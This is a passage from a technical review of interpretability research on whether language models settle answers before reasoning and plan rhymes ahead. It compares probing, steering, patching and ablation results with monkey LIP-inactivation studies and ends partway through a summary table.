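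In another 20% of the sample, the premises were true but the conclusion did not follow. One model correctly noted that limes were the cheapest fruit, then rejected the statement that they were. Cox and colleagues argue that the steering must have bypassed the reasoning to change such answers. They acknowledge that the steering may have acted directly on the answer tokens, because they steered those too. So even these cases do not show that a decision made before the reasoning caused the answer.

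The results differed for a reasoning model, OpenAI's GPT-OSS 20B. The probes scored above 0.9 only on anachronisms, and even there steering changed barely more answers than a random direction did. Cox and colleagues suggest that models trained to reason may rely more on what they write. This is plausible, but they tested only one reasoning model, and Esakkiraja and colleagues steered two others.

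### Running the same prompt again

Running the same prompt repeatedly can also test whether the choice has already been made, without altering anything inside the model. The runs do not differ until the software samples the first token, so they all begin their reasoning from the same internal state. If the runs end in different answers, that state can't have settled the choice and at most made one answer more likely.

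In *Committed Before Reasoning*, Jo (2026) asked Qwen3-8B whether to walk or drive to a car wash 100 metres away. The right answer is to drive, since the car has to be there, but the model recommended walking in 194 of 210 runs. It recommended driving in ten runs, nine of them with reasoning, and gave no clear answer in six. Jo used five versions of the instructions, each with and without reasoning, and the model recommended walking in at least 85% of the sampled runs in every version. Each prompt that led to "drive" in some runs therefore led to "walk" in others, so the state before the reasoning strongly favoured "walk" but did not rule out "drive".

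### When the answer stops changing

In *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later*, Datta, Zhao and colleagues (2026) cut off a model's reasoning after each sentence and made it answer immediately, to track how its answer changed. With Qwen3-4B, this forced answer changed at some point in only 32% of questions. After the last change, the model wrote 760 more tokens on average.

The average hides large differences between tasks. When Qwen3-4B had to choose one tool from a list, its forced answer stayed the same throughout in 98% of cases, compared with 59% for multiple-choice questions, 54% for writing a search query, and 19% for problems with numerical answers. Excluding brief flips raised the figure for numerical problems only to 24%. The other five models and settings showed the same contrast between tool choices and numerical answers. The tool-call experiments may therefore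 overstate how often models settle early, because reasoning seems to change tool choices less often than it changes most other answers.

The proportion of questions on which a model's answer never changes is more informative about whether models decide early than how much text follows the last change. If a model changed its answer exactly once, at a random point in the reasoning, half of the text would come after the change on average, so a long stretch of text after the last change is no sign that models tend to decide early.

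Even an answer that never changes may not be a finished decision. A forced answer is the answer the model would give if it had to stop now, and it may be only a best guess that the later reasoning happens to support. Datta and colleagues did show that much of the later text is unnecessary in practice. When they used a probe to decide when to stop, they could save about 500 tokens per question and lose only about two percentage points of accuracy. But text that rarely changes an answer can still be a useful check, just as a flu test that confirms a diagnosis could have overturned it.

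When the forced answer changes and the new one becomes final, the early signal can't have been a finished decision about the final answer. This usually happens with numerical problems, where the model probably has to work through the steps before it has an answer.

### A leaning or a feature of the question?

A leaning toward an answer is harder to distinguish from a feature of the question, because on easy questions the two are nearly the same. One of the anachronism questions describes a man speaking into his iPhone during the bombardment of Iwo Jima. A model that detects the clash of dates has almost answered the question. When Cox and colleagues converted the probe directions into tokens, as the logit lens does, they found general concepts such as "impossible" for the anachronism questions instead of answer labels. They conclude that the probes detect concepts that determine the answer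 in context, rather than a separate record of the chosen answer.

In their study of hints, Mirtaheri and Belkin controlled for some features of the question by giving three models the same multiple-choice questions without a hint and then with a hint for each option in turn. They called a response "motivated" if the model moved from another answer to the hinted one. A probe can't identify these cases just by reading which option is correct or which one the hint favours, because it also has to predict whether the hint will change the answer.

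Mirtaheri and Belkin kept only responses whose reasoning did not mention the hint. Before the reasoning began, their probes separated the motivated cases from all the others with average scores of 0.65 to 0.82. Among cases where the model ended on the hinted option, the probes did about as well as another language model that read the whole chain of thought. So a model's susceptibility to a hint is partly predictable in advance. But the probes may be detecting how difficult the question is or how plausible the hinted option looks, since both probably affect whether a hint works. They also did not test whether the signal influences the answer.

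Jo's experiment gives a more direct warning that an early signal may not reflect a choice already made. Jo used an "activation oracle", a language model trained to answer questions about another model's internal activity, rather than training a probe. Just before Qwen3-8B gave its recommendation, the oracle answered "walk" for 10 of 16 runs that ended in "walk" and for 5 of 6 that ended in "drive". For unrelated prompts, it answered "walk" only 17% of the time. The oracle was clearly responding to something about the car-wash question, but its answers did not distinguish the runs by their outcome.

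Jo suggests that the model defaults to walking and that longer reasoning occasionally overrides this default late in the process. The oracle may instead have been detecting how strongly a short distance suggests walking, which would be the same in every run. With six "drive" runs and readings from only one layer, the data are too limited to distinguish between these explanations. The oracle's answers also depended heavily on how Jo worded the question. When its input included the words of the recommendation itself, it identified "walk" in 11 of 16 runs if Jo offered it the two options, but in only 2 of 16 if Jo asked what answer the model would give.

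A better test would be to change the model's state at the last position of the prompt and then let it reason without further intervention. Gong and colleagues made this kind of change for replies without reasoning, but Esakkiraja and colleagues and Cox and colleagues kept steering throughout the response. If the final answer followed the changed state even when the reasoning pointed the other way, that would be good evidence of an early decision. If it followed the reasoning, the early state would be a leaning at most. Researchers could also run borderline prompts many times and check whether the early signal matches the proportion of runs that end in each answer, as it should if the signal is a leaning.

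For now, the best explanation of the early signals in these models seems to be that the model starts with a leaning, probably produced by features of the question, that reasoning can still change. On simple questions and tool choices, the leaning is often strong enough that reasoning seldom changes the result. But no experiment has shown that a reasoning model finished deciding before it began to reason.

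### Where the comparison with Libet holds

In both cases, researchers found a signal before the apparent moment of choice, and many inferred that the choice had already been made. Either signal could instead come from a state that only makes an outcome more likely. The instructions also determined much of the outcome. Libet's participants had agreed to move before the recording began, and a prompt that asks for a song but offers only a volume control leaves a model little to decide.

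However, the averaging problem does not apply to the model studies. Researchers find the readiness potential by starting from a movement and examining the brain activity before it, which selects moments when the signal was high. In the model studies, researchers read the signal at a fixed point and include cases with either outcome, so their probes do predict the outcome. The signals in models are therefore better evidence of an early leaning than the readiness potential is.

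An early leaning is also less surprising in a language model than in Libet's participants. They had no reason to prefer one moment to another, so a signal well before the movement seemed to need explaining. A model receives the whole question before it starts to reason, and the question often has a right answer. Processing the question is likely to give the model some information about that answer.

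Participants in Libet's experiment reported the time of their urge after they had moved, so their reports could not have caused the movements. A model's chain of thought, by contrast, becomes input to every later forward pass, and the experiments with misleading text show that it can change the answer. The reasoning can therefore affect which answer the model gives even if it poorly explains how the model first came to favour an answer.

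## Does a model hold a plan for later words, and where?

The choices discussed so far ended in a single answer or action. When a model writes a sentence, it may already have chosen a word that it won't write for several more tokens. It doesn't need to choose ahead, because each forward pass only has to produce probabilities for the next token.

Rhyming couplets are a good test of whether a model plans ahead. If the first line ends with "grab it", the second has to end with a rhyme such as "rabbit" or "habit" and still make sense. A model could improvise the second line word by word and choose a rhyme only at the end, or it could plan by choosing "rabbit" first and then writing a line that leads there. Few words rhyme with "grab it", so an improvised line may have no sensible ending that rhymes. Researchers can check rhymes with a pronouncing dictionary, and they can change the rhyme while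 barely changing the meaning, for instance by replacing "fright" with "fear".

Any plan for a later word would have to be in the model's internal states at some token position. In a rhyming couplet, the model could first represent the second line's rhyme word at the last word of the first line (the cue word), at the line break after it, or only when it reaches the end of the second line.

### Forward and backward planning

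*Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) divides planning into two parts. In forward planning, an internal state represents a later word or concept and causes the model to write it. In backward planning, the same state also causes the model to write words that prepare for that later word or concept. Suppose a model completes "The capital of Texas" with "is Austin". If the model already represents Austin at the word "Texas", and removing that representation stops it from writing "Austin", this is forward planning only, because the model would write "is" whatever the capital was.

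By this definition, a successful probe is not evidence of a plan. Hanna and Ameisen give the example of a model that writes 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on. A probe could predict many of its later tokens, but the task requires no planning. A model may also represent words it never writes. *Before the Choice* (2026) cites experiments in which models' internal states preserved information about correct continuations that the models did not use.

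### A plan at the line break

The best-known evidence of planning comes from a 2025 Anthropic study of Claude 3.5 Haiku. The researchers gave the model the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and it continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". To examine its internal activity, they used a transcoder, a second network trained to reproduce the outputs of the model's MLPs. A transcoder has many units, called features, and only a few are active at a time. Ideally, each feature stands for one concept.

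Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. *What's the Plan?* (Maar, Paperno and colleagues, 2026) recounts that when the Anthropic team suppressed the "rabbit" features, the model wrote "His hunger was a powerful habit" instead. The middle of the line changed along with its ending, as backward planning would predict, since "like a starving" leads to "rabbit" but not to "habit".

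The team also tested where the plan was. *Planning or Improvisation?* (Jacopin, 2026) describes how they suppressed both rhyming words and injected a feature for "green" from another poem, at one token position at a time. The ending changed only when they did this at the line break. In a random sample of 25 poems, injecting a planned word there made the line end with that word 70% of the time.

This is strong evidence that activity at the line break can influence a word several tokens later, but it is less clear how often the model plans this way. The researchers found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined, either because the transcoder missed some or because the model does not always plan. Jacopin points out that the researchers did not report how strongly they injected the features or how probable the injected words were beforehand. Maar and colleagues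 note that the study did not analyse activity at the cue word, so the rhyme may have been represented there too.

Since both "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, the model had probably narrowed the options but not yet chosen one. Similarly, the monkeys' premotor neurons represented several possible movements before the monkeys chose one.

Newer Claude models show similar signs of planning. The Decoder article *Claude's hidden inner monologue is now readable* describes an experiment in which swapping one internal word representation for another changed the rhyme the model had planned.

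### From the cue word to the line break

Outside researchers can't examine Claude's internal activity, so they have looked for the same mechanism in open models. In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) tested 14 models from the Qwen3, Gemma 3 and Llama 3 families, with 0.6 to 70 billion parameters. They first trained probes to predict the word that would end the second line of a couplet. That word came about eight tokens after the line break on average, and probes at the line break predicted it far better than probes predicted a token eight positions ahead in ordinary text. In ordinary text, probes did no better than a guess based on word frequencies.

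In the largest model of each family, the probes were also clearly more accurate at the line break than at the first token of the second line. In Gemma 3, this gap grew from 11 percentage points at 1 billion parameters to 38 points at 27 billion. So the larger models encode the rhyme at the line break, but attention may just have copied information there from the cue word.

Ma and Rui used activation patching to test whether the models use this information. They took the state at one position from a line ending in "fear", inserted it into a run on the same line ending in "fright", and checked whether the model's second line rhymed with "fear". The table shows how often the rhyme changed in five models when Ma and Rui replaced the state in every layer at once. Each figure comes from 100 lines, 20 for each of five pairs of prompts.

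| Model | Replaced at the cue word | Replaced at the line break |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 76% | 1% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 75% | 2% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 78% | 0% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 90% | 0% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 85% | 67% |

In the nine models not shown, replacing the state at the line break changed the rhyme at most 7% of the time. Only Gemma 3 27B made much use of the rhyme information at the line break, although probes could also detect it there in the largest Qwen and Llama models.

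The effects at the cue word are harder to interpret. Replacing the cue word's state in every layer is nearly the same as replacing the word itself, and a similar problem arose when Wu and colleagues swapped activity across a whole request. The effects show that the model takes the rhyme from the first line, as any rhyming model must, but not that it has chosen an ending.

Patching one layer at a time in Gemma 3 27B showed that the token position controlling the rhyme changes from the cue word to the line break partway through the layers. In the early layers, changing the state at the cue word usually changed the rhyme. Around layer 30 of 62, this effect fell sharply, and changing the state at the line break began to work instead. The line-break effect peaked at layer 33, where it redirected 63% of lines. That figure is uncertain (48% to 78%) because the test used only five pairs of prompts,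 but steering produced the same pattern. The change happens while the model processes the prompt, before it writes any of the second line.

Ma and Rui caution that the state at the line break might affect the rhyme only when someone replaces that state. But changing the cue word's state in the upper layers no longer changes the rhyme, which suggests otherwise. It should still have an effect if later tokens normally took the rhyme from the cue word in those layers.

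To find which components carry out the handoff, Ma and Rui replaced the outputs of individual attention heads at the line break, but no single head had a measurable effect. They then ranked the heads by the share of their attention at the line break that went to the cue word, which was at least 95% for each of the top three. Replacing the outputs of these three together still had almost no effect, but replacing those of the top five, all in layers 28 and 30, redirected 46% of lines.

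A stricter test isolated the route from the cue word through these heads:

1. Run the model on the original line, but replace the state at the cue word with the state from the line that needs a different rhyme.

2. Record what the five heads now write at the line break.

3. Run the model on the original line again without changing the cue word, and insert only the recorded outputs at the line break.

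This redirected 57% of lines, compared with the 63% that Ma and Rui redirected by replacing the whole state at layer 33. Patching MLPs in the same way had no effect. As in the toy example of a choice made by adding, testing one component at a time would have missed the mechanism.

Even Gemma 3 27B can rhyme without attending to the line break. It still rhymed well when Maar and colleagues blocked attention to either the line break or the cue word alone, but it did poorly when they blocked both. The model can therefore get the rhyme in more than one way, even if it normally relies heavily on the line break.

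Maar and colleagues also found that steering at the line break worked well in a second open model, Gemma 2 9B, which Ma and Rui did not test. In four examples, Maar's team measured the difference in score between a continuation that suited the original rhyme and one that suited the new rhyme. Changing the outputs of just two attention heads reproduced 59% to 93% of steering's effect on this difference. The heads attended to both the cue word and the line break throughout the second line but mattered mainly near its end.

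### No sign of a plan at the line break in small models

Jacopin tried to reproduce the Haiku results in four open models with 0.6 to 2.6 billion parameters. He made seven test cases from different combinations of model, transcoder and rhyme. In each case, he injected a feature for a rhyming word at every position of a poem that stopped just before its last word. As in Haiku, the injection worked at only one position. But that position was the final token of the prompt in six cases and the token before it in the seventh, never a line break. The effect was strong enough to change the text much in only two cases.

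Random features also tended to have their greatest effect at the final token, although that effect was far smaller. An injection there has the most direct route to the output, so the location alone is weak evidence about planning.

A poem that stops just before the rhyme also leaves the model nothing to plan. Jacopin therefore stopped other poems at the last line break and let the models write the whole final line. In Gemma 2 2B, injecting "around" at the line break made it the first word of 703 of 720 lines but did not change the rhyme. A typical line was "Around the beach he soon found out", which still rhymed with the poem's original cue word, "about".

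The injection had no clear effect on the rhyme. The number of lines that ended in "around" or a word that rhymes with it rose from 21 to 38, but some of these lines just repeated the injected word at the end. Without them, the number rose only from 17 to 23, which could easily be chance.

These tests may have failed because Jacopin injected the wrong features, so he also used patching, which does not depend on features. In pairs of poems that differed only in the cue word, he replaced one poem's entire state at the line break, in every layer, with the other's. The rhyme changed to match the other poem in 11 of 1,260 lines, compared with 4 when he changed nothing, a difference that chance could explain.

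The test used only Gemma 2 2B, which rhymed with its own cue word 28% of the time, and this limited how many rhymes could change. The test was still large enough to detect a change in 1.4% of lines. The two states at the line break differed measurably, so the model encoded something about the cue word there but didn't use it for the rhyme.

Jacopin calls his results "a boundary condition rather than a refutation", since larger models may plan at the line break even though these small ones do not. He also considers whether his features missed an existing plan, but the patching result makes this less likely. He thinks the simplest explanation is that the small models choose the rhyme when they reach it, but he declines to call this a finding because it rests on a failure to find a plan.

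His patching test also left the cue word's state unchanged, so the small models could still have taken the rhyme from there, as most of the models Ma and Rui tested did. The lack of a plan at the line break therefore fits either improvisation or a plan at the cue word.

### Do the words in between lead to the rhyme?

To test for backward planning, Maar and colleagues removed the first line of each couplet and the last word of the second line, then had the model complete the second line. If a model writes "And stood for years, enduring every trick" to rhyme with "brick", the words before "trick" may make "trick" a likely ending even after the line containing "brick" is removed. In all 23 models they tested, which had 1 to 32 billion parameters, the new last word belonged to the original rhyme family more often than expected by chance.

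Maar and colleagues also steered the models towards new rhymes by adding the average difference in activations between two rhyme families at a single token of the first line. When they steered Gemma 2 9B from "-ick" to "-ain", the most likely ending of the line changed from "every trick" to "sun and rain". In most models, the words before the new rhyme predicted it about as well as the original words had predicted the original rhyme. They conclude that models with at least 1 billion parameters plan.

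Some of this effect could come from the poem's subject. Lines that rhyme with "night" may often be about darkness or light, so a steering vector averaged over them could encode this theme as well as the sound. The second line would then contain related words even if the model had not planned its ending. The test also doesn't show how far ahead a model plans, because a short phrase such as "in the" before "night" can make the rhyme more likely.

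Hanna and Ameisen reached a more cautious conclusion about Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. They steered the models by altering features for the rhyme's sound at the end of the first line. The largest model then produced the new rhyme about 40% of the time, compared with about 60% for ordinary rhymes without steering. This is evidence of forward planning, and the middle of the line often changed too. But with the steering still on, the model ended the altered line with the new rhyme no more often than it did the original line, so the new words did not seem to lead up to that rhyme.

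The circuit they traced fits this result. The larger Qwen3 models show little sign of planning when they begin the second line. Near the end of that line, features that detect this position become active, and attention heads then copy the rhyme's sound from the end of the first line. This is more like looking up a rule when it becomes relevant than writing towards a word already chosen. Hanna and Ameisen also found a few features in the larger models that seemed to prepare short phrases, such as "in the night".

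Planning one word ahead may be easier. A model that completes "Someone who handles financial records is" with "an accountant" has to choose between "a" and "an" before it writes the noun. Hanna and Ameisen studied the features of five Qwen3 models, and only the one with 14 billion parameters reliably wrote "an" when the next word required it. The two smallest always chose "a". In the larger models, features for the coming noun were active before the article. Suppressing them made a correct "an" less likely, and strengthening them helped the models that had failed to choose "an". The effect was much weaker when the researchers held the other features fixed, so the noun features raised the score of "an" at least partly through those other features.

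A probing study supports the same conclusion. *How Do Language Models Represent and Use Phonological Information for Allomorph Selection?* (2026) used a probe to predict the word after the article from the model's state just before the model chose between "a" and "an". In the best result, that word was among the probe's top five predictions in about 90% of cases.

### Why the studies disagree

The disagreement is partly about what counts as planning. Besides the couplets, Maar and colleagues steered models' answers to simple questions, and the proportions of "a" and "an" moved in the expected direction in all 23 models. Hanna and Ameisen looked for models that reliably chose the right article. A small model can pass the first test and fail the second because its representation of the noun may influence the article too weakly to determine it.

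The studies also differ in whether they look for a planned word or a planned sound. When Maar and colleagues tried to steer between the rhyming words "night" and "light", the probability of the target word changed by at most 20 percentage points in Gemma 2 9B and 50 in Gemma 3 27B. Steering between rhyme families worked better. These models may select a sound well before a word, in which case a test for planned words could miss much of the planning.

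The method of Nainani, Watts and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*, may have this problem. They count a feature as part of a plan only if it meets two conditions: it must point to a specific later token, and suppressing it must change the next token, change at least one token in between, and remove the later token from the text. When they gave Gemma 2 2B the carrot couplet, it wrote "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit", and no feature met both conditions. Features for "habit" mattered only at the last step. This is evidence that the model had not planned the word "habit", but the model could still have represented the sound it needed.

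The same model seemed to plan in some coding tasks. In one, it had to sort records by their second element, which Python numbers 1. A feature for "1" was already active several tokens before the "1", when the model was about to write a comma. When Nainani and colleagues suppressed this feature, the model closed the bracket instead of writing the comma, and "1" never appeared. They interpret this as a plan to write "1". However, closing the bracket ended the instruction that needed the "1", so the number would have disappeared whatever made the model close it. Of 60 tasks that the model could solve, their method identified planning in 13 and improvisation in 11, and was inconclusive for the other 36.

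The method researchers use to find features can also affect their conclusions. The Anthropic team started from a finished rhyme and traced its causes back through the network, which can uncover features that act early. Jacopin searched for features that directly raise the score of a rhyming word, and such features work best near the output. He had no suitable tool for tracing causes backwards in these models, and he says the difference in method alone can lead to opposite conclusions.

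Model size probably explains some of the remaining differences. Hanna and Ameisen found that both kinds of planning improved with size in Qwen3, with forward planning developing first. They suggest that planning is hard to learn and that ordinary training does little to encourage it. In ordinary training, the model predicts each token of an existing text, so even if it fails to predict "an", the text supplies the right article before the model has to predict "accountant". Reinforcement learning might encourage planning more, because the model has to continue from its own output.

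But model size can't explain where the plan is. Steering at the line break worked in Gemma 2 9B, while patching there did nothing in Gemma 3 12B and almost nothing in Llama 3.1 70B. Nobody has identified the difference in design or training that causes this. A researcher who finds no plan at one position therefore can't conclude that the model has none. Even in Gemma 3 27B, a researcher who patched the line break only in the early layers would have missed the plan.

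## What does switching off a part show about where a decision is made?

Gemma 3 27B normally relies on the line break for its rhymes, but it can still rhyme when researchers block attention to the line break. Someone who ran only that test might wrongly conclude that the model never uses it.

The same problem arises whenever removing a part leaves a choice unchanged. The part may have played no role in the choice, or other parts may have compensated for its loss. Neuroscientists have disagreed about which explanation applies to LIP, the parietal area whose neurons gradually fire faster as evidence builds up for the target they respond to most strongly.

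### A strong signal that the monkeys could do without

In *Dissociated functional significance of decision-related activity in the primate dorsal stream*, Katz, Yates and colleagues (2016) compared LIP with MT, a visual area that responds to motion. Two monkeys watched a moving pattern for about a second and then looked at one of two targets to report its direction. The researchers first measured how well each neuron's activity predicted the choice across trials with identical motion, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. LIP neurons averaged 0.70 and MT neurons 0.54.

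They then silenced each area with muscimol, the drug that Stine and colleagues injected into the colliculus. Silencing MT reduced the monkeys' sensitivity to the motion by 68.5%. Silencing LIP, in 21 sessions, reduced it by 3.7%, which could easily be chance, and did not bias the monkeys towards either target. LIP therefore seemed not to matter to the choice, even though it predicted the choice better than MT did.

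The drug had clearly reached LIP. Electrodes showed that it had silenced the neurons there, and when the monkeys could look at either of two targets for a reward, they chose the one on the affected side about 9% less often. Katz and colleagues also looked for signs that the brain was compensating for the loss. The monkeys did not start a session badly and then recover, and the effect did not change over the sessions. Placing both targets on the affected side, to limit how much the other half of the brain could help, made no clear difference either. The researchers concluded that LIP's signal does not appear to be critical for these decisions, but they did not rule out that other areas process the same information in parallel.

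### A bias that faded while the tissue stayed silent

Jeurissen, Shushruth and colleagues (2022), in *Deficits in decision-making induced by parietal cortex inactivation are compensated*, silenced part of LIP on one side of the brain in four monkeys, and they estimate that this part was about 1.5 times the volume that Katz's team silenced. Three monkeys received muscimol. In the fourth, they used a virus to give LIP neurons a receptor that let another drug silence them. Two of the monkeys judged the direction of moving dots, and the other two judged which of two targets had appeared first.

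All four monkeys became biased against the target on the side opposite the silenced tissue. In sessions with a clear bias, they were initially correct on only about 60% of trials when that target was the right answer, compared with 80% to 100% when the other was. The bias faded over a few hundred trials and was almost gone after 500. In the three monkeys that received muscimol, it was also weaker in later sessions, which were days apart. The silenced tissue did not recover during the sessions, so something else must have changed to reduce the bias.

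Jeurissen and colleagues suspect that the earlier experiments silenced too few of the relevant neurons, which would make the effect smaller and compensation quicker. Their data offer a little support for this. In one session they injected 8 microlitres of muscimol instead of the usual 20 and saw no effect on behaviour. Katz's team had injected a similar amount, 7.4 microlitres on average. But this was a single session, the monkey's fourth, when the effect was already shrinking, and Katz's team found no sign that larger doses had larger effects. The tasks also differed, in that the motion in the earlier study was easy to see, so those monkeys may have had less need to add up evidence over time.

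Jeurissen and colleagues conclude that "causation does not imply necessity". LIP can normally influence a decision even if the animal is able to decide without it, just as a commuter may cross the same bridge every day and still get to work when it closes. Silencing an area tests whether the animal can decide without it, not whether the animal was using it before.

We don't know what made up for the loss. It could have been the rest of LIP, LIP on the other side of the brain, or frontal areas with similar signals. Or perhaps no area took over LIP's work. The main effect was a bias that made the monkeys miss rewards, so they could have learned to correct for it. At the end of their sessions, two of the monkeys still strongly preferred pieces of fruit on the unaffected side, so whatever had changed was specific to the practised task, as we would expect if they had learned from its rewards.

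Conversely, if silencing an area disrupts a choice, the decision may still be made elsewhere, because the silencing may have affected another area. In *Somatosensory cortex shapes perceptual decision bias via the superior colliculus* (Nam, Shin and colleagues, 2026), silencing a touch area of the cortex changed how readily mice reported a touch on their whiskers. But in mice with damage to the colliculus, silencing the touch area caused no further impairment, so its effect seems to depend on the colliculus. The result can also vary with the animal's state. In *Strategy-dependent causal relationships between large-scale cortical activity and perceptual decisions* (Mohammadi, Pillow and colleagues, 2026), silencing parts of the cortex tended to make mice more biased towards one side when they were following the evidence, and less biased when already favouring a side.

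### Self-repair in language models

McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2023) reported a similar problem in language models in *The Hydra Effect*. They gave a 7-billion-parameter model 1,209 prompts that asked for facts. They measured each layer's importance by how much its output directly added to the score of the leading token, and separately by how far that score fell when they replaced the layer's output with its output from a different prompt. In most layers the fall was smaller than the direct contribution. It should be at least as large, because later layers also lose whatever information the layer gave them.

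When the researchers replaced the output of one attention layer, a later attention layer often contributed more than usual. They named this the Hydra effect, after the mythical monster that regrew its severed heads. Late-layer MLPs, which normally lower the leading token's score, also lowered it less. At the middle layers, the two changes together restored about 70% of the lost score.

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, tested the effect of removing single attention heads on ordinary text. If a head adds 0.5 to the right token's score, but removing the head lowers the score by only 0.2, the rest of the network has made up the other 0.3. They found this repair in several families of models, but it was usually incomplete and varied greatly from one token to the next. Sometimes the score rose after they removed a head that had been adding to it.

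Some of the repair comes from simple rescaling. Before a model converts its final vector into scores, it adjusts the vector to a standard length. Removing a head's output usually shortens the vector, so the model scales up everything that remains. If a token's score is 10, and removing a head takes away 0.5 but raises the scale by 2%, the new score is

(10 − 0.5) × 1.02 = 9.69

The score falls by 0.31 instead of 0.5. By a rough estimate, rescaling made up for about 30% of a head's direct contribution. Rescaling can make a removal look less harmful, but it can't change which token is ahead, because it multiplies every token's score by the same factor.

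Another part comes from components that were offsetting the removed head's effect. Suppose that an early component adds 1.0 to a token's score and a later component subtracts 0.7 in response. Removing the first also stops the subtraction, so the score falls by only 0.3, even though nothing has taken over the first component's role. Rushing and Nanda found small sets of neurons in the last MLP layer that behave like this.

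### Is there a backup at all?

More recent work suggests that much of what looks like repair is this kind of opposition. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, asked four models whether statements were true or false. In each model, one or two neurons had a surprisingly large influence. When the researchers set those neurons to the values they would have had for the opposite statement, the score gap between the right and wrong answers shrank by 53% to 57%, but on average the models still favoured the right answer.

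The researchers then varied the signal from these neurons in steps and measured how much other, mostly later, units contributed to the right answer. Within the normal range of the signal, a unit's contribution E followed a straight line:

E = a + γλ

Here λ is 1 when the signal is normal, 0 when it is absent and −1 when it is reversed, while a and γ are fixed numbers for each unit (a can differ between true and false statements). If a = 0 and γ = −0.4, the unit normally lowers the score by 0.4 and has no effect when the signal is absent. Removing the signal therefore raises the unit's contribution by 0.4, which looks like repair even though the unit has followed the same rule throughout. A true backup would stay at its usual level until the signal became weak and then switch on.

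Of the 81 units that the signal could reach, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of these worked against the signal. Lines fitted at three strengths of the signal also predicted the units' contributions at two strengths in between, with a typical error of 9% of the unit's range. Rescaling explained at most 4.5% of the compensation that Ahmad and colleagues checked. In a second task, GPT-2 small, an older model, had to complete a sentence with the right person's name. Seven of the ten attention heads that the intervention could reach followed the same rule, and all seven worked against the signal. This is good evidence that much of the apparent repair in these tasks needs no special response to the damage. But in the true-or-false task, Ahmad and colleagues picked units linked to words for truth and falsity, so they could have missed other kinds of backup.

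Opposition between components is also common in undamaged models. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2026) found that layers in five of seven model families partly reversed what the previous layer had written. Doubling the previous layer's output strengthened the reversal. Removing that output made some layers write in the direction of the missing output instead, which an experimenter using ablation could easily mistake for a backup.

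Opposition may not be the whole explanation. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) removed ten attention heads from a small model one at a time. By the tenth removal, the heads that had been lowering the score had almost stopped doing so, but certain other heads contributed more. These backup heads did not respond the same way when the experimenters cut only the direct connections to them from the removed heads, so their response seems to depend on less direct routes.

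Testing a few components can also hide how much a model depends on a larger group. *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026) examines induction heads, which help a model continue a repeated passage by finding what came next the first time. Removing the five clearest examples from GPT-2 large reduced its benefit from repetition by only 3.6%. In Pythia-2.8B, removing the whole group of heads that work closely together reduced the benefit by 97.1%, while removing equally many heads from outside the group reduced it by 2.9%. But the group contained 443 of the model's 1,024 heads, so it is hardly a specific location.

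### Compensation with and without learning

A language model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, stay fixed during a forward pass. If a researcher removes a head and runs the same prompt a thousand times, the other components respond in the same way every time, though the sampled token may differ. The model isn't learning to cope without the head, so any compensation must come from connections that were already there.

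Training could have produced those connections, but it is unclear why it would prepare a model for damage that doesn't occur in use. McGrath and colleagues ruled out dropout, a technique that randomly switches off parts of a model during training, because their models were trained without it. Rushing and Nanda suggest that several heads may be able to do the same job, and that the first to do it normally removes the signal that the job still needs doing. If that head is missing, the signal stays and a later head responds to it. They present this as speculation and list evidence against it.

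The monkeys' compensation developed over several days and hundreds of trials with LIP silenced, which suggests that their brains changed in some lasting way. Jeurissen and colleagues also cite a faster example, in which monkeys compensated for the loss of MT activity within a single trial. This is closer to what happens in a forward pass. To produce the nearest equivalent of the slower kind in a language model, one would remove a head and then train the model further.

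Researchers who silence an area in an animal should therefore look at the first trials afterward, because an average over a whole session can hide a large early effect. Timing doesn't matter in a model, where researchers can hold all later components at their original values to measure what the removed part contributed directly.

### Where a model stores a fact and where one can change it

If ablation can miss a part that matters, we might hope to find it by changing the choice from a particular site. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, tested a similar idea for facts. They used causal tracing, a form of activation patching that locates a fact in three steps:

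1. Run the model on a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in the city of" and record its internal activity.

2. Add random noise to the tokens for "The Space Needle". In this example, the probability of "Seattle" falls from 0.92 to 0.001.

3. Restore the original activity at one group of layers and see how much of the probability returns. A large recovery suggests that these layers carry the fact.

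They then used an editing method called ROME, which changes the weights in one layer's MLP so that the model gives a chosen false answer. They did this for 652 facts in GPT-J, a 28-layer model. If tracing finds where the model stores a fact, edits should work best there.

A stronger tracing signal did not predict a more successful edit. At layer 6, the usual layer for these edits, facts with a stronger signal were slightly harder to change (a correlation of −0.13). Across all the layers tested, the choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in success, and adding the tracing result explained only another 0.1%. This is partly because editing worked at almost every layer. Edits achieved 99% of the possible increase in the false answer's probability at layer 6, and over 96% at every other layer tested except the last. This left little for tracing to predict, and it also shows that a successful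 edit is weak evidence about where the fact was stored.

Hase and colleagues suggest an explanation: "Many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do." An edit at one layer may override what other layers add. They found much the same in a second model, and when they tried to erase or strengthen facts instead of replacing them. Both models are small and old by current standards, and the prompts were short factual statements, so the result may not fully apply to choices such as whether to call a tool.

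### From steering to a decision site

Steering changes activity instead of weights, but it raises the same difficulty. If adding a vector at layer 13 changes a model's choice, later layers respond to that vector. But the model may not normally put the information there, or it may also use several other routes. Electrical stimulation has the same problem in animals. In earlier experiments, stimulating LIP neurons that favoured one target slightly biased monkeys towards it, but Katz and colleagues point out that the current can also activate connected areas.

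Failed steering is not conclusive either, because the next layer may undo a weak push. Patrawala and colleagues suggest this may be why effective steering can require values up to ten times a feature's normal maximum. But we can learn little from a push that strong about how the model chooses without interference.

Combining the methods gives better evidence than using any one alone. In the table, "readable" means a probe can predict the choice from the site, "steerable" means a push of normal size changes the choice, and "removal matters" means removing the site changes the choice.

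| Readable | Steerable | Removal matters | What one can conclude |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Yes | The site probably helps to make the choice, though others may too |
| Yes | Yes | No | The site can influence the choice, but it is not a bottleneck |
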